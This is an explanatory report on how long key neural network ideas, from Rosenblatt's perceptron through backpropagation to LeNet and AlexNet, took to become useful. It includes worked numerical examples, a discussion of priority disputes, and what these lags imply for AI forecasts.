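# How long AI's key ideas took to become useful, from the perceptron to ChatGPT, and what that says about forecasts

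## How to measure the wait between an idea and its use

Most current artificial intelligence, from chatbots to image generators, runs on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers published several of the main ideas behind these programs between the 1950s and the 1980s, decades before anyone could do much with them. Forecasters are interested in such delays because what AI can do in ten or twenty years may depend on ideas that do not work yet.

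The delay between an idea and its use means little without the two dates used to measure it. Writers on AI choose different dates, so the same stretch of history can give a delay of 12 years or 42.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, which researchers often call neurons because brain cells loosely inspired them. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes a result to the layer above. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how much the first unit's output counts in the second unit's total.

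MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) uses the example of a network that has to decide whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The photograph is 100 by 100 pixels, so the bottom layer has 10,000 units, each holding the brightness of one pixel. The next two layers have a few thousand units each, and the top layer has two, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". The weights are random at the start, so the answer is effectively random too.

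Training turns those random weights into useful ones. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as a process in which an algorithm repeatedly updates the weights to reduce the loss on the training data. The loss, or error, is a single number for how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, squared the difference between each output and the desired output, added up the squares and halved the sum.

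To reduce the error, the algorithm needs to know which way to move each weight. That information is the gradient: a list of numbers, one per weight, for how the error changes when that weight moves a little. A very small case can be worked by hand. Take a single unit with two inputs, 1 and 2, and weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Its output is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1. If the right answer is 2, the error is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5. Each entry in the gradient is the output minus the right answer, times the matching input, which comes to −1 for the first weight and −2 for the second. Both entries are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error, and the second weight has twice the effect. The simplest training rule subtracts a small fraction of the gradient from the weights. With a fraction of one tenth, the weights become 0.6 and 0.45, the output rises to 1.5, and the error drops from 0.5 to 0.125.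 (Units in a real network also pass their total through a curved function, which this example leaves out.)

With many layers, the gradient is harder to find because a weight near the bottom affects the error only through the units above it. One could nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network, but a network with a million weights would need a million and one runs for a single small improvement. Backpropagation, the method in the 1986 paper, finds the whole gradient in one backward pass from the output layer to the input layer. The general technique, reverse-mode differentiation, also has uses far from AI. In his history of it, *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, the mathematician Andreas Griewank (2012) writes that finding the gradient of a single output takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for the original calculation, however many variables there are.

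*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described the perceptron, a learning machine that did not need any of this. It adjusted a single layer of weights, which is easy to correct.

Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. (Some writers also use "compute" for the chips that do the work.) By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, and the compute behind the biggest models had been growing about fivefold a year. A run of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would take everyone on Earth around a billion years if each person did one calculation every five seconds without a break, according to *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

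### Four dates in the life of an idea

An idea's "invention" and "success" can each refer to several different events, so this report gives four dates for every case in the sections that follow: when someone first stated the idea, when someone first showed that it worked, when it first outperformed its rivals on a task people cared about, and when it came into wide use.

An idea counts as stated once someone has described it, completely enough to follow, in a document others can consult. This rule leaves out private discoveries, which are hard to date. Griewank reports that Gerardi Ostrowski used the backward calculation in chemical engineering about five years before the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described it in his 1970 master's thesis. Ostrowski's account appeared only in 1971, so the thesis comes first. Rosenblatt noted in the first footnote of his 1958 article that it was mainly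 an adaptation of an earlier report. Under the same rule, that might shift the perceptron's start by a year or so, which is small compared with lags of several decades.

Showing that an idea works takes an experiment, but the problem can be tiny. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained one network to recognise whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, which took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows. They trained another on 100 of the 104 facts in two invented family trees, and it then got the remaining four right. Neither task had a practical use, but the experiments showed that units in the middle of a network could learn useful features by themselves. Researchers often publish a method together with the first experiment on it, and then the first two dates are the same.

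A harder test is whether the new method beats the best alternatives on a task that matters to people other than its inventors, which requires an accepted way of comparing them. For networks with many layers, the standard choice is 2012, when a University of Toronto team trained a network, later known as AlexNet, on a large collection of images called ImageNet. Its performance in image recognition was unprecedented, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts, and the present boom followed. ImageNet dates only from 2009, so an idea can reach its third date late partly because no one had yet built a suitable benchmark.

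Wide use is the vaguest of the four, since there is no agreed number of users at which it begins. The time taken to reach it also varies by profession. Coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinical work and physician training. The same kind of network can be widely used in one profession and barely used in another, so a date for wide use should come with the product or profession it refers to.

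The choice of end date depends on what one wants to predict. Someone forecasting when AI will be able to do a task should measure to the third date, while someone forecasting its effect on hospitals or jobs has to measure to the fourth.

### Four lags from the same history

The perceptron and backpropagation show how much the measured wait depends on the dates chosen. Besides Rosenblatt's article, Linnainmaa's thesis, the 1986 paper and AlexNet, the comparison needs to include *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), which set out what perceptrons could not do.

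| From | To | Years | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958, Rosenblatt's article | 1970, Linnainmaa's thesis | 12 | From one idea to the statement of another |
| 1969, Minsky and Papert's book | 1986, the paper by Rumelhart and colleagues | 17 | From a famous criticism to a famous answer |
| 1958, Rosenblatt's article | 1986, the paper by Rumelhart and colleagues | 28 | From a one-layer learning machine to a well-known method for many layers |
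| 1970, Linnainmaa's thesis | 2012, AlexNet | 42 | From the statement of a method to its lead on an important task |

All four subtractions are correct, but only the 42-year interval runs from when an idea was stated to when it beat its rivals. The 12-year interval measures how long it took to think of something new, not how long an existing idea took to become useful. The 28-year interval begins with one method and ends with another.

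The 17-year interval is a common choice, but a usable procedure existed on paper for the last 16 of those years, because Linnainmaa's thesis appeared one year after the book. The people who needed the procedure did not have it. The interval is therefore easy to misread as the time researchers took to find a way around a known obstacle. A forecaster would treat a field that lacks an idea quite differently from one where the idea exists but researchers have not noticed it.

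One can fairly object to starting in 1970, because Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors in computer arithmetic. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a historical survey, credits him with apparently the first explicit and efficient description of backpropagation, but notes that he did not mention neural networks. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, gives him "priority but no paternity", because his thesis was in Finnish and did not influence neural network research. On Liu's account, Paul Werbos worked the method out in 1971 but did not manage to publish it until around 1982, after which neural network researchers took it up. If the idea being timed is training neural networks, and not just the underlying mathematics, 1982 is a reasonable start and the lag to AlexNet shrinks to about 30 years.

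There is also a case for an earlier start. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* traces the ingredients to work on control problems in the early 1960s, including a simplified derivation by Stuart Dreyfus in 1962. Counting from 1962 gives 50 years. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of computer methods for finding gradients, traces the essence of the technique to a principle of control theory from around 1960. Defensible starting points therefore give a wait of between 30 and a little over 50 years, if the end is fixed at 2012. The 1970 thesis is a sensible middle choice because it contains the full procedure in general form, but the resulting figure of 42 years should carry a margin of about ten years on either side.

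Moving the end date makes a larger difference. Counting from 1970, the lag is 16 years if the 1986 demonstrations with the symmetry detector and the family trees count as success, and 42 years if success means AlexNet's win on real photographs in 2012.

### Why forecasters care

Many forecasts of AI concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AGI more strictly, as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A forecaster who uses a stricter definition can arrive at a later date than one who agrees about everything else.

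They also disagree about whether current methods will get there with more compute and data, or whether something new has to come first. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up scenarios for 2030 for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In one, progress stalls, and a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs is one possible cause. In another, progress accelerates as such breakthroughs add to the gains from scale. The OECD judged both plausible, along with two scenarios in between.

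If capable AI does need a new idea, a forecast has to include both the time until someone states the idea and the lag from then until it gets ahead of its rivals. The long lags in AI's history could mean that AGI is probably far off, because ideas take decades to mature. But they could also mean that the idea AGI needs has already been published and much of its lag has passed, since good ideas have often been in print for decades before anyone could use them.

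The 2017 MIT Technology Review article contains both readings. It raises the possibility that researchers had got nearly all they could out of backpropagation, which might mean a plateau. A few lines later, it points readers looking for the next big thing to people working "on ideas that don't really work yet".

The choice of dates changes the forecast under either reading. If the missing idea was published in 2020, a forecaster who took the 12-year interval as a guide would expect it to become useful in 2032, and one who took the 42-year interval would expect 2062.

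## From the perceptron to backpropagation, 1958 to 1986

### The perceptron and its learning rule

The United States Navy introduced the perceptron to the public in 1958 as a thinking machine, though it was then a simulation on an IBM 704 computer. Its inventor, the Cornell scientist Rosenblatt, told *The New Yorker* that it was "a self-organised machine that can learn". A hardware version, the Mark I, filled a room. According to Liu, it had a 20-by-20 grid of photocells for an eye. In Rosenblatt's usual design, fixed random wiring carried signals from the eye to a middle layer of units, and only the connections from that layer to the output changed as the machine learned.

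Each learning unit takes the weighted total of its inputs and adds one more adjustable number, the bias. It outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. After each example, the learning rule changes every weight:

w becomes w + η(y − ŷ)x

Here x is the input on a connection, w is its weight, y is the right answer, ŷ ("y-hat") is the unit's answer, and η (eta) sets the step size. If the unit is right, y − ŷ is zero and the weights don't change. If it gave 0 and should have given 1, every weight whose input was on goes up. If it gave 1 and should have given 0, those weights go down. The bias follows the same rule, with an input that is always 1.

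For example, a unit can learn the logical function "or", which is 1 when at least one of two inputs is 1. Suppose η is 1, both weights and the bias start at zero, and the unit repeatedly goes through the four possible inputs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). It makes its first mistake on (0,1), and the correction raises the second weight and the bias to 1. It makes three more mistakes over the next two sweeps, after which both weights are 1, the bias is back at 0, and the unit gets all four cases right. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the weights gets every example right, the rule will find one after a finite number of mistakes.

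In the early 1960s Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff built a similar device, the Adaline. They measured the error on the unit's total, before it was turned into a 0 or a 1, which let them use gradient descent, making repeated small moves against the gradient as in the previous section's hand-worked example. The operator of the first Adaline entered a pattern by flipping 16 switches, read the error off a voltmeter and turned knobs to adjust the weights. Widrow later applied single Adalines very successfully to adaptive antennas and to noise on telephone lines, so learning in one layer was useful long before learning in several layers was of much use.

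### A function that one layer cannot compute

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It looks hardly more complicated than "or", but no single unit can compute it. Suppose one could, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b. Each of the four possible inputs then imposes a condition:

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
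| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no weights satisfy all four conditions, and training cannot find any.

XOR is the smallest case of parity, the problem of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on. Minsky and Papert discussed parity at length in *Perceptrons*. It is hard for a single layer because changing any one input reverses the right answer, while a single layer tends to give similar answers to similar inputs.

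Adding one hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, is enough for a network to solve XOR. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave an example in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), the technical report that preceded their famous paper. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit with a weight of 1, and it switches on only if its total exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives both inputs with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2, and it switches on if its total exceeds 0.5. That total is 0 with no inputs on, 1 with one on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 with both on, so the output unit switches on only when exactly one input is on.

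Minsky and Papert had already noted in their 1969 book that a network with enough hidden units can represent any required mapping from inputs to outputs, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged in their report. But such a network still needs the right weights, and Minsky and Papert pointed out that there was no learning rule for hidden units as powerful as the perceptron's.

### Why the perceptron rule did not extend to more layers

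The perceptron rule needs the right answer for each unit it corrects. The person training the network supplies that answer for an output unit, but nobody knows what a hidden unit should have output on a given example, because working out what that unit should compute is part of the problem.

The gradient offers a way round this, because it requires only the effect of each weight on the final error. With step-shaped units, however, that effect is almost always zero. In the XOR network with only the first input on, for example, the hidden unit's total is 1, below its threshold of 1.5. Raising the first weight from 1 to 1.01 brings the total to 1.01, so the hidden unit stays off, and the output and the error don't change. The gradient is therefore zero, and can't be used to work out whether the weight should go up or down. At the threshold itself, the output jumps and the slope is infinite,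 so the gradient is no more useful there.

Removing the step altogether does not work either. If each unit just passes on its total, a stack of layers can compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. A hidden unit's output therefore has to be a smooth but nonlinear function of its total.

Early researchers tried other ways to train hidden units. In 1962 Rosenblatt described a "back-propagating error-correction procedure", which is where the name comes from. It used rules of thumb to turn errors at the output into error signals for the hidden units. He found that the hidden layer had to learn much more slowly than the output layer, or the system became unstable. Widrow and Hoff combined several Adalines by majority vote. When the majority was wrong, they corrected the units closest to switching their output. Liu finds it puzzling that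 people who already trained one layer by gradient descent spent years on such methods without trying a smooth unit. Widrow said later that they would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, but that nobody at the time knew anything about using smooth units.

### Backpropagation by the chain rule

Smooth units commonly use the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which Rumelhart and colleagues used in most of their experiments. It rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the total t increases. Its slope is easy to compute from the unit's output h, because it equals h(1 − h). The slope is largest when the output is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero near 0 and 1, so the weights of units with outputs near 0.5 change the most.

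The smallest network with a hidden unit has one input x, one hidden unit and one output unit, joined in a chain by the weights w₁ and w₂. (Biases are left out.) It computes:

- the hidden unit's output, h = σ(w₁x)
- the final output, ŷ = σ(w₂h)
- the error, E = ½(ŷ − y)²

The chain rule of calculus says that if one quantity affects another through a series of steps, the overall rate of change is the product of the rates at each step. The second weight affects the output unit's total, the total affects ŷ, and ŷ affects the error. Multiplying those three rates, starting from the error, gives

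∂E/∂w₂ = (ŷ − y) × ŷ(1 − ŷ) × h

where ∂E/∂w₂ means the rate at which the error changes with w₂. The first weight has further to go, through the hidden unit and then through w₂:

∂E/∂w₁ = (ŷ − y) × ŷ(1 − ŷ) × w₂ × h(1 − h) × x

Both products begin with the same two factors. Backpropagation computes that shared part once, as an error signal for the output unit, and reuses it. In a network of any size, each output unit has the signal δ = (ŷ − y)ŷ(1 − ŷ). To find a hidden unit's signal, the algorithm multiplies the signal of each unit the hidden unit feeds by the connecting weight, adds the results and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's slope. The gradient for any weight is the signal of the unit above it times the output of the unit below it. Since each layer needs only the signals from the layers above, the calculation starts at the output and works back to the input.

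Now for some numbers. Let the input be 1, the right answer 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden output | σ(0.5 × 1) | 0.622 |
| Final output | σ(1 × 0.622) | 0.651 |
| Error | ½ × (0.651 − 1)² | 0.0610 |
| Signal at the output unit | (0.651 − 1) × 0.651 × 0.349 | −0.0794 |
| Gradient for w₂ | −0.0794 × 0.622 | −0.0494 |
| Signal at the hidden unit | −0.0794 × 1 × 0.622 × 0.378 | −0.0187 |
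| Gradient for w₁ | −0.0187 × 1 | −0.0187 |

Subtracting the whole gradient (a step size of 1) raises w₁ to 0.519 and w₂ to 1.049. The output rises slightly, to 0.659, and the error falls slightly, to 0.0582. Training consists of many such steps.

To check the result, one can raise w₁ alone from 0.5 to 0.51 and run the network again. The error falls by about 0.00019, and dividing that change by 0.01 gives −0.019, which agrees with backpropagation. This method needs an extra run for each weight. That is easy with two weights, but a network that Terrence Sejnowski trained soon afterwards to read English text aloud had 18,629. Backpropagation replaces the extra runs with a single backward pass, which, as Rumelhart and colleagues noted, has the same computational complexity as the forward pass.

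According to Werbos, Minsky once experimented with a "jitters" machine that changed selected variables by brute force, a slow method that estimated one derivative at a time. Werbos thought the machine's failure had put Minsky off this whole line of research.

### Who had the method, and when

Versions of the backward calculation appeared repeatedly over 25 years. The table draws on Liu and on *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022). The two disagree about who deserves credit but mostly agree on the dates.

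| When | Who | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1962 | Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus | A backward calculation of derivatives for control problems |
| 1962 | Rosenblatt | The name, and a rule of thumb for sending errors back |
| Early 1960s | Widrow and Hoff | Gradient descent for one layer, and a voting scheme for two |
| 1967 | Shun'ichi Amari | A proposal to train all layers of a network together by gradient descent |
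| 1970 | Linnainmaa | The full, efficient procedure, with no mention of neural networks |
| 1971 to 1982 | Werbos | The procedure for networks of smooth units |
| 1982 | Rumelhart | The same, found independently |
| 1985 | David Parker and Yann LeCun | Similar rules, also found independently |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | A short paper in *Nature* with experiments |

The control theorists' claim rests on how close their mathematics came to backpropagation. Control theory deals with steering a system, such as a car or a rocket, towards a goal while minimizing some quantity, such as the fuel used. An engineer may want to know how pressing the pedal slightly harder at one moment would change the fuel used over the whole trip. The standard method works backwards from the end of the trip, calculating how a small change in the car's position or speed at each moment would affect the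 total. This is very nearly backpropagation, with layers in place of moments, weights in place of pedal positions and the network's error in place of fuel. Liu argues that a "slight generalization" of a technique widely known among control theorists in the 1950s would have been enough.

Schmidhuber grants that Kelley had a precursor of backpropagation but sees a wider gap between the two than Liu does. The methods of the 1960s used standard matrix calculations to pass derivatives from each stage to the one before it. Unlike them, Linnainmaa's method handled connections that skip stages and saved computation when most of the possible connections were missing. Neither refinement matters much for a simple layered network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so Liu is more convincing on this point.

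The mathematics was within reach by about 1960, but people had to see that neural networks needed it. Liu's guesses about why they missed this include bad luck, which he lists first, and the belief that real neurons fire all or nothing, so a model neuron must output 0 or 1. He also suggests that researchers thought of their machines as logic circuits and distrusted gradient descent because it might settle on a poor solution. Knowing control theory was evidently not enough to overcome such views. Larry Ho, whom some people now credit jointly with Bryson for inventing backpropagation, sat on Werbos's committee at Harvard, and Werbos remembers him as one of those who doubted that the method would work.

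Werbos's own account, which Liu takes from a 1993 interview, is the best evidence of the obstacles a correct idea could face. Around 1971 he proposed the method as a project for a computer course, and his teachers said he would have to prove some theorems first. The committee later told him to find a patron for the work. One candidate, Stephen Grossberg, told him that it had either been done before or was wrong. Another, Minsky, objected that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. When Werbos wrote up a simplified version, the committee agreed that it would work but found it too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He got his PhD in 1974 by using the method in a model that forecast nationalism and political assimilation. A journal article in 1978 mentioned the technique, but the appendix that explained it was cut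 for length. The account is one-sided and based on 20-year-old memories, and some of the quotations are probably inaccurate, but the long delay before publication is documented.

Who deserves credit for backpropagation depends on which contribution is being credited. Schmidhuber names Linnainmaa as the first to publish the method and Werbos as the first to propose it for neural networks, in 1982. He describes the work of Rumelhart and his colleagues as an experimental analysis of a known method, and he complains that those who republished it in the 1980s failed to cite their predecessors, even in later surveys. Schmidhuber acknowledges that some readers see a conflict of interest in his writing a history he helped make, and he gives his own team's work a prominent place. His judgements of importance should therefore be treated with care, but anyone can check the publication dates, and his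 case on those is strong.

Liu would call Werbos the originator, partly because neural network researchers quickly took up the method after 1982. The evidence that Werbos influenced them is thin. In an interview that Liu quotes, Rumelhart said he had no idea Werbos had worked on the problem, and he counted at least three independent discoveries. The 1986 paper does not cite Werbos.

### What Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams added

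Even the researchers who rediscovered backpropagation took a while to believe in it. Rumelhart worked out the method in 1982, after deciding that a general way to train a network on XOR would revive the field. Hinton told him it would fail for two reasons. If all the weights started out equal, the hidden units would receive identical corrections and never become different from one another. The network would also get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although much better settings exist elsewhere. Starting with small random weights solved the first problem, but the second put Hinton off, and he went back to his own rival method, the Boltzmann machine. Rumelhart had prepared slides on backpropagation for a meeting in 1983 but chose to talk about something else.

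Hinton returned to backpropagation after more than a year of trouble with Boltzmann machines. According to Liu, he asked ten students for help, none of them agreed, and he wrote the program himself over a weekend. His first test was a network that had to encode eight input patterns in three hidden units and reproduce them as output. He expected the hidden units to settle on the eight binary codes from 000 to 111. The weights looked wrong for that, and he concluded that the method was not much good. Then he noticed that the error was zero. The solution printed in the 1985 report suggests why he was confused. Some of the hidden units had settled at 0.5, which the all-or-nothing units of a Boltzmann machine could not do.

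The report contains the evidence that changed people's minds about local minima. The team trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and training got stuck in a local minimum only twice. One successful run took 558 sweeps through the four patterns. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that networks with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations on average to learn XOR, while networks with 32 needed about 120. Larger networks learned in fewer presentations in almost all of the team's simulations. In the *Nature* paper, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had met bad local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and that adding a few connections provided paths around them.

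The paper's main contribution was to show what the hidden units learned. In the family-tree network described earlier, every person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality or generation. After training, one hidden unit mostly distinguished the English family from the Italian one, another represented a person's generation, and a third represented the branch of the family. The two family trees had the same shape, though the network was not given this information. Because the other units largely did not depend on nationality, the network could apply what it had learned about one family to the other.

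Linnainmaa's thesis contained nothing of this kind. Werbos had shown that the calculation worked on real data, but for a statistical model of politics. Amari has a stronger claim to have come first. According to Schmidhuber, Amari and his student Saito trained a five-layer network with two adjustable layers in the late 1960s, and it learned useful internal representations and sorted patterns that no single layer could separate. Rumelhart accepted in the interview that Amari probably had the idea too, but said that he "didn't do anything with it", which is unfair if Schmidhuber is right about the experiment. The 1986 paper was still the first to combine the efficient method with varied experiments and a close look at the hidden units, and it appeared in a journal that scientists in every field read.

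### Did the 1969 book cause the delay?

In the usual story, *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks and the 1986 paper revived it. An April 2026 article from the Indian Institute of Science still gives "an age-old tale of scientific rivalry" as a key reason AI took so long after Rosenblatt. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* says the book caused most researchers to neglect the field. It also wrongly gives "x OR y" as the function the perceptron could not learn, though a perceptron learns it after four corrections.

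The seventeen-year figure probably comes from the reference list of the *Nature* paper, which has only four entries: a book by Rosenblatt, Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, LeCun's 1985 paper and a chapter by the same team. Anyone who learned the history from that list would see a problem posed in 1969, an answer in 1986 and almost nothing in between.

The book's theorems are not solely to blame, since they concern networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and everyone involved knew that hidden units could do more. But Minsky and Papert went beyond the theorems and gave their opinion that possible extensions of the perceptron were sterile. In *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert), Papert wrote that people had read the book as proof that the neural network approach was dead, although it demonstrated "something much less than this". He admitted that it was misleading to suggest that one-layer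 perceptrons were the heart of the field.

Liu thinks the usual story has the order of events wrong, and that most researchers had already left by 1969 because they could not get larger networks to learn. Widrow and Hoff fit this account well. They gave up out of frustration with their two-layer machine, not because of a theorem, and Hoff went to Intel, where he helped invent the microprocessor. A few careers can't show why most researchers left, but the technical obstacle was real and predated the book.

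*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996), examines how the book came to be understood as it was. In the 1960s, people could still interpret Minsky and Papert's results in several ways. Olazaran argues that one interpretation, that neural networks had no future, became the official one as symbolic AI established itself. This rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, had its own funding and authorities. Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), describes the controversy as closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. Once such a dispute is over, the losing side finds it increasingly hard to get others to listen.

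That fits what happened to Werbos very well. But Olazaran also holds, as a matter of method, that technical superiority is a result of how a controversy ends and so cannot explain why it ended that way. This rules out in advance that neural networks lost in the 1960s partly because they did not work very well. Widrow had every reason to keep trying to make his two-layer machine learn, and no committee was stopping him, but it did not learn.

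Schmidhuber rejects the story for another reason. In 1965, four years before the book, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Ukraine published a working method for training networks with many layers. It added one layer at a time, fitted each by regression and pruned the units that did not help. By 1971 they had a network eight layers deep. Research continued through the 1970s in the Soviet Union and Japan, so the winter was mostly limited to the English-speaking world. The delay was still real, because the people who later made backpropagation famous worked in the United States and had missed most of that research.

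The book did not start the decline, but the conclusion people drew from it probably helped keep a correct method from being noticed in the 1970s. Minsky's objections suggest that this was only part of the reason. He told Werbos that the biology was wrong. In an interview with Olazaran published in 1991, he said that he had known of Werbos's idea but had thought it impractical, because it needed something like 100,000 repetitions, tended to get stuck and would have been too slow on the computers of 1970. He was wrong about how often networks get stuck, but his point about computers was stronger. Schmidhuber estimates that computation became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and it is unclear whether an earlier discovery would have achieved much without that.

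### The four dates for backpropagation

| Stage | Date | Other defensible dates |
|---|---|---|
| First stated | 1970, Linnainmaa's thesis | 1960 to 1962 for the control-theory versions; 1982 for Werbos's proposal for neural networks |
| First shown to work | 1986, the *Nature* paper | 1985 for the technical report; 1974 for Werbos's political forecasts |
| First ahead of its rivals on a task people cared about | 2012, AlexNet | See the next section |
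| In wide use | The years after 2012, among researchers in image recognition | Later in most other professions |

After the 1986 demonstration, backpropagation needed another 26 years, far more data and much faster chips to get ahead of its rivals.

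## From backpropagation to AlexNet, 1986 to 2012

Ten years after the 1986 paper, American banks were using networks trained with backpropagation to read cheques. Yet by the late 1990s most machine learning researchers had given up on the method. AlexNet, which revived their interest in 2012, had much the same design as the cheque reader but about a thousand times as many weights.

### One small filter for the whole image

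If every unit in the first hidden layer of an ordinary neural network connects to every pixel of an image, the network has to learn to recognize a pen stroke separately in each place one might appear. That takes a great many weights and training examples.

A convolutional network uses the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. Suppose the image is a single row of six pixels, 0 0 1 1 0 0, where 1 means ink, and the filter has two weights, −1 and 1. At each position, the network multiplies the two pixels under the filter by the two weights and adds the results. Sliding the filter along the row gives 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. The 1 marks the left edge of the stroke and the −1 marks the right edge. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 1, 0, −1. The same pattern appears one place to the right, so the network does not have to learn to detect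 the edges again at the new position.

Real filters are two-dimensional, and backpropagation sets their weights. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) used filters of five by five pixels in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. Their first layer applied four filters at 576 positions each, giving 2,304 units. Each filter had 25 weights and a bias, so the layer needed only 104 adjustable numbers. Connecting every unit to every point of the 28-by-28 input would have taken about 1.8 million.

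Each layer of filters fed into a layer that averaged its outputs in blocks of four. This discards some detail about position, which is useful because handwriting varies. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a seven, which has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke near the bottom. It remains a seven if any of these moves a little.

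The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima had published a network with this alternating structure, the neocognitron, in 1980. Its design drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's findings about cells in the visual system of cats. The neocognitron learned without being given the right answers. LeCun and his co-authors wrote that no procedure like backpropagation was available at the time to train the whole network on labelled examples. Linnainmaa's thesis had described one in 1970, but hardly anyone working on neural networks knew about it. Both parts of the convolutional network were therefore in print by 1980, and LeCun's team combined them on real images in 1989.

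### Reading zip codes and cheques

LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto before moving to Bell Labs in 1988. The United States Postal Service supplied his team with handwritten digits from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The team used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing.

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described the first of two networks. That network got 5% of the test digits wrong. The second had 2,578 adjustable numbers, about a quarter as many, and misread 3.4% of a test set that also included 700 printed digits. All its mistakes were on handwriting, so its error rate there was about 4.6%. To bring that down to 1%, the network had to reject the 9% of handwritten digits it classified with the least confidence. Training took about three days on a workstation.

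The cheque reader used a larger network, LeNet-5, with about 60,000 adjustable numbers. The team had not considered a network that complex in 1989 because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had. Banks thought automatic reading was worth paying for once a system could read half the cheques with under 1% errors and pass the rest to people. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly and also misread 1%. The new system did better than other commercial systems in an independent test in 1995, and banks across the United States used it from June 1996. At one point it read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the country, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI.

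The network's contribution to the 1995 win is hard to measure because the test compared complete systems, which also had to find the amount on the cheque, separate the digits and apply rules about how people write sums of money. LeCun and his co-authors attributed the gain over their previous system partly to a bigger network trained on more data, and partly to the software around it.

### Why researchers turned to support vector machines

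The support vector machine, a method associated with Vladimir Vapnik, who was also at Bell Labs, compares each new image with selected training examples and weighs the similarities. Training sets the weights so that the boundary between two classes leaves the widest possible margin on either side. The method has only one layer of learned weights. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues called it "a clever reincarnation of Perceptrons" in their course slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*.

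The 1998 paper compared many methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 60,000 for training and 10,000 others for testing. The error rates below are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Ordinary network, two hidden layers | 3.05% |
| LeNet-1, a small convolutional network | 1.7% |
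| Standard support vector machine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies of the training digits added | 0.8% |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |
| Three convolutional networks combined | 0.7% |

The standard support vector machine made less than a third as many errors as the ordinary one-hidden-layer network. It had no built-in knowledge of images, and would have done just as well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same way. Convolutional networks could match it, but only because specialists had designed them around the structure of images. Their main advantage on this task was speed. The standard support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to classify one digit, more than 30 times as many as LeNet-5, although a later version needed almost as few as LeNet-5.

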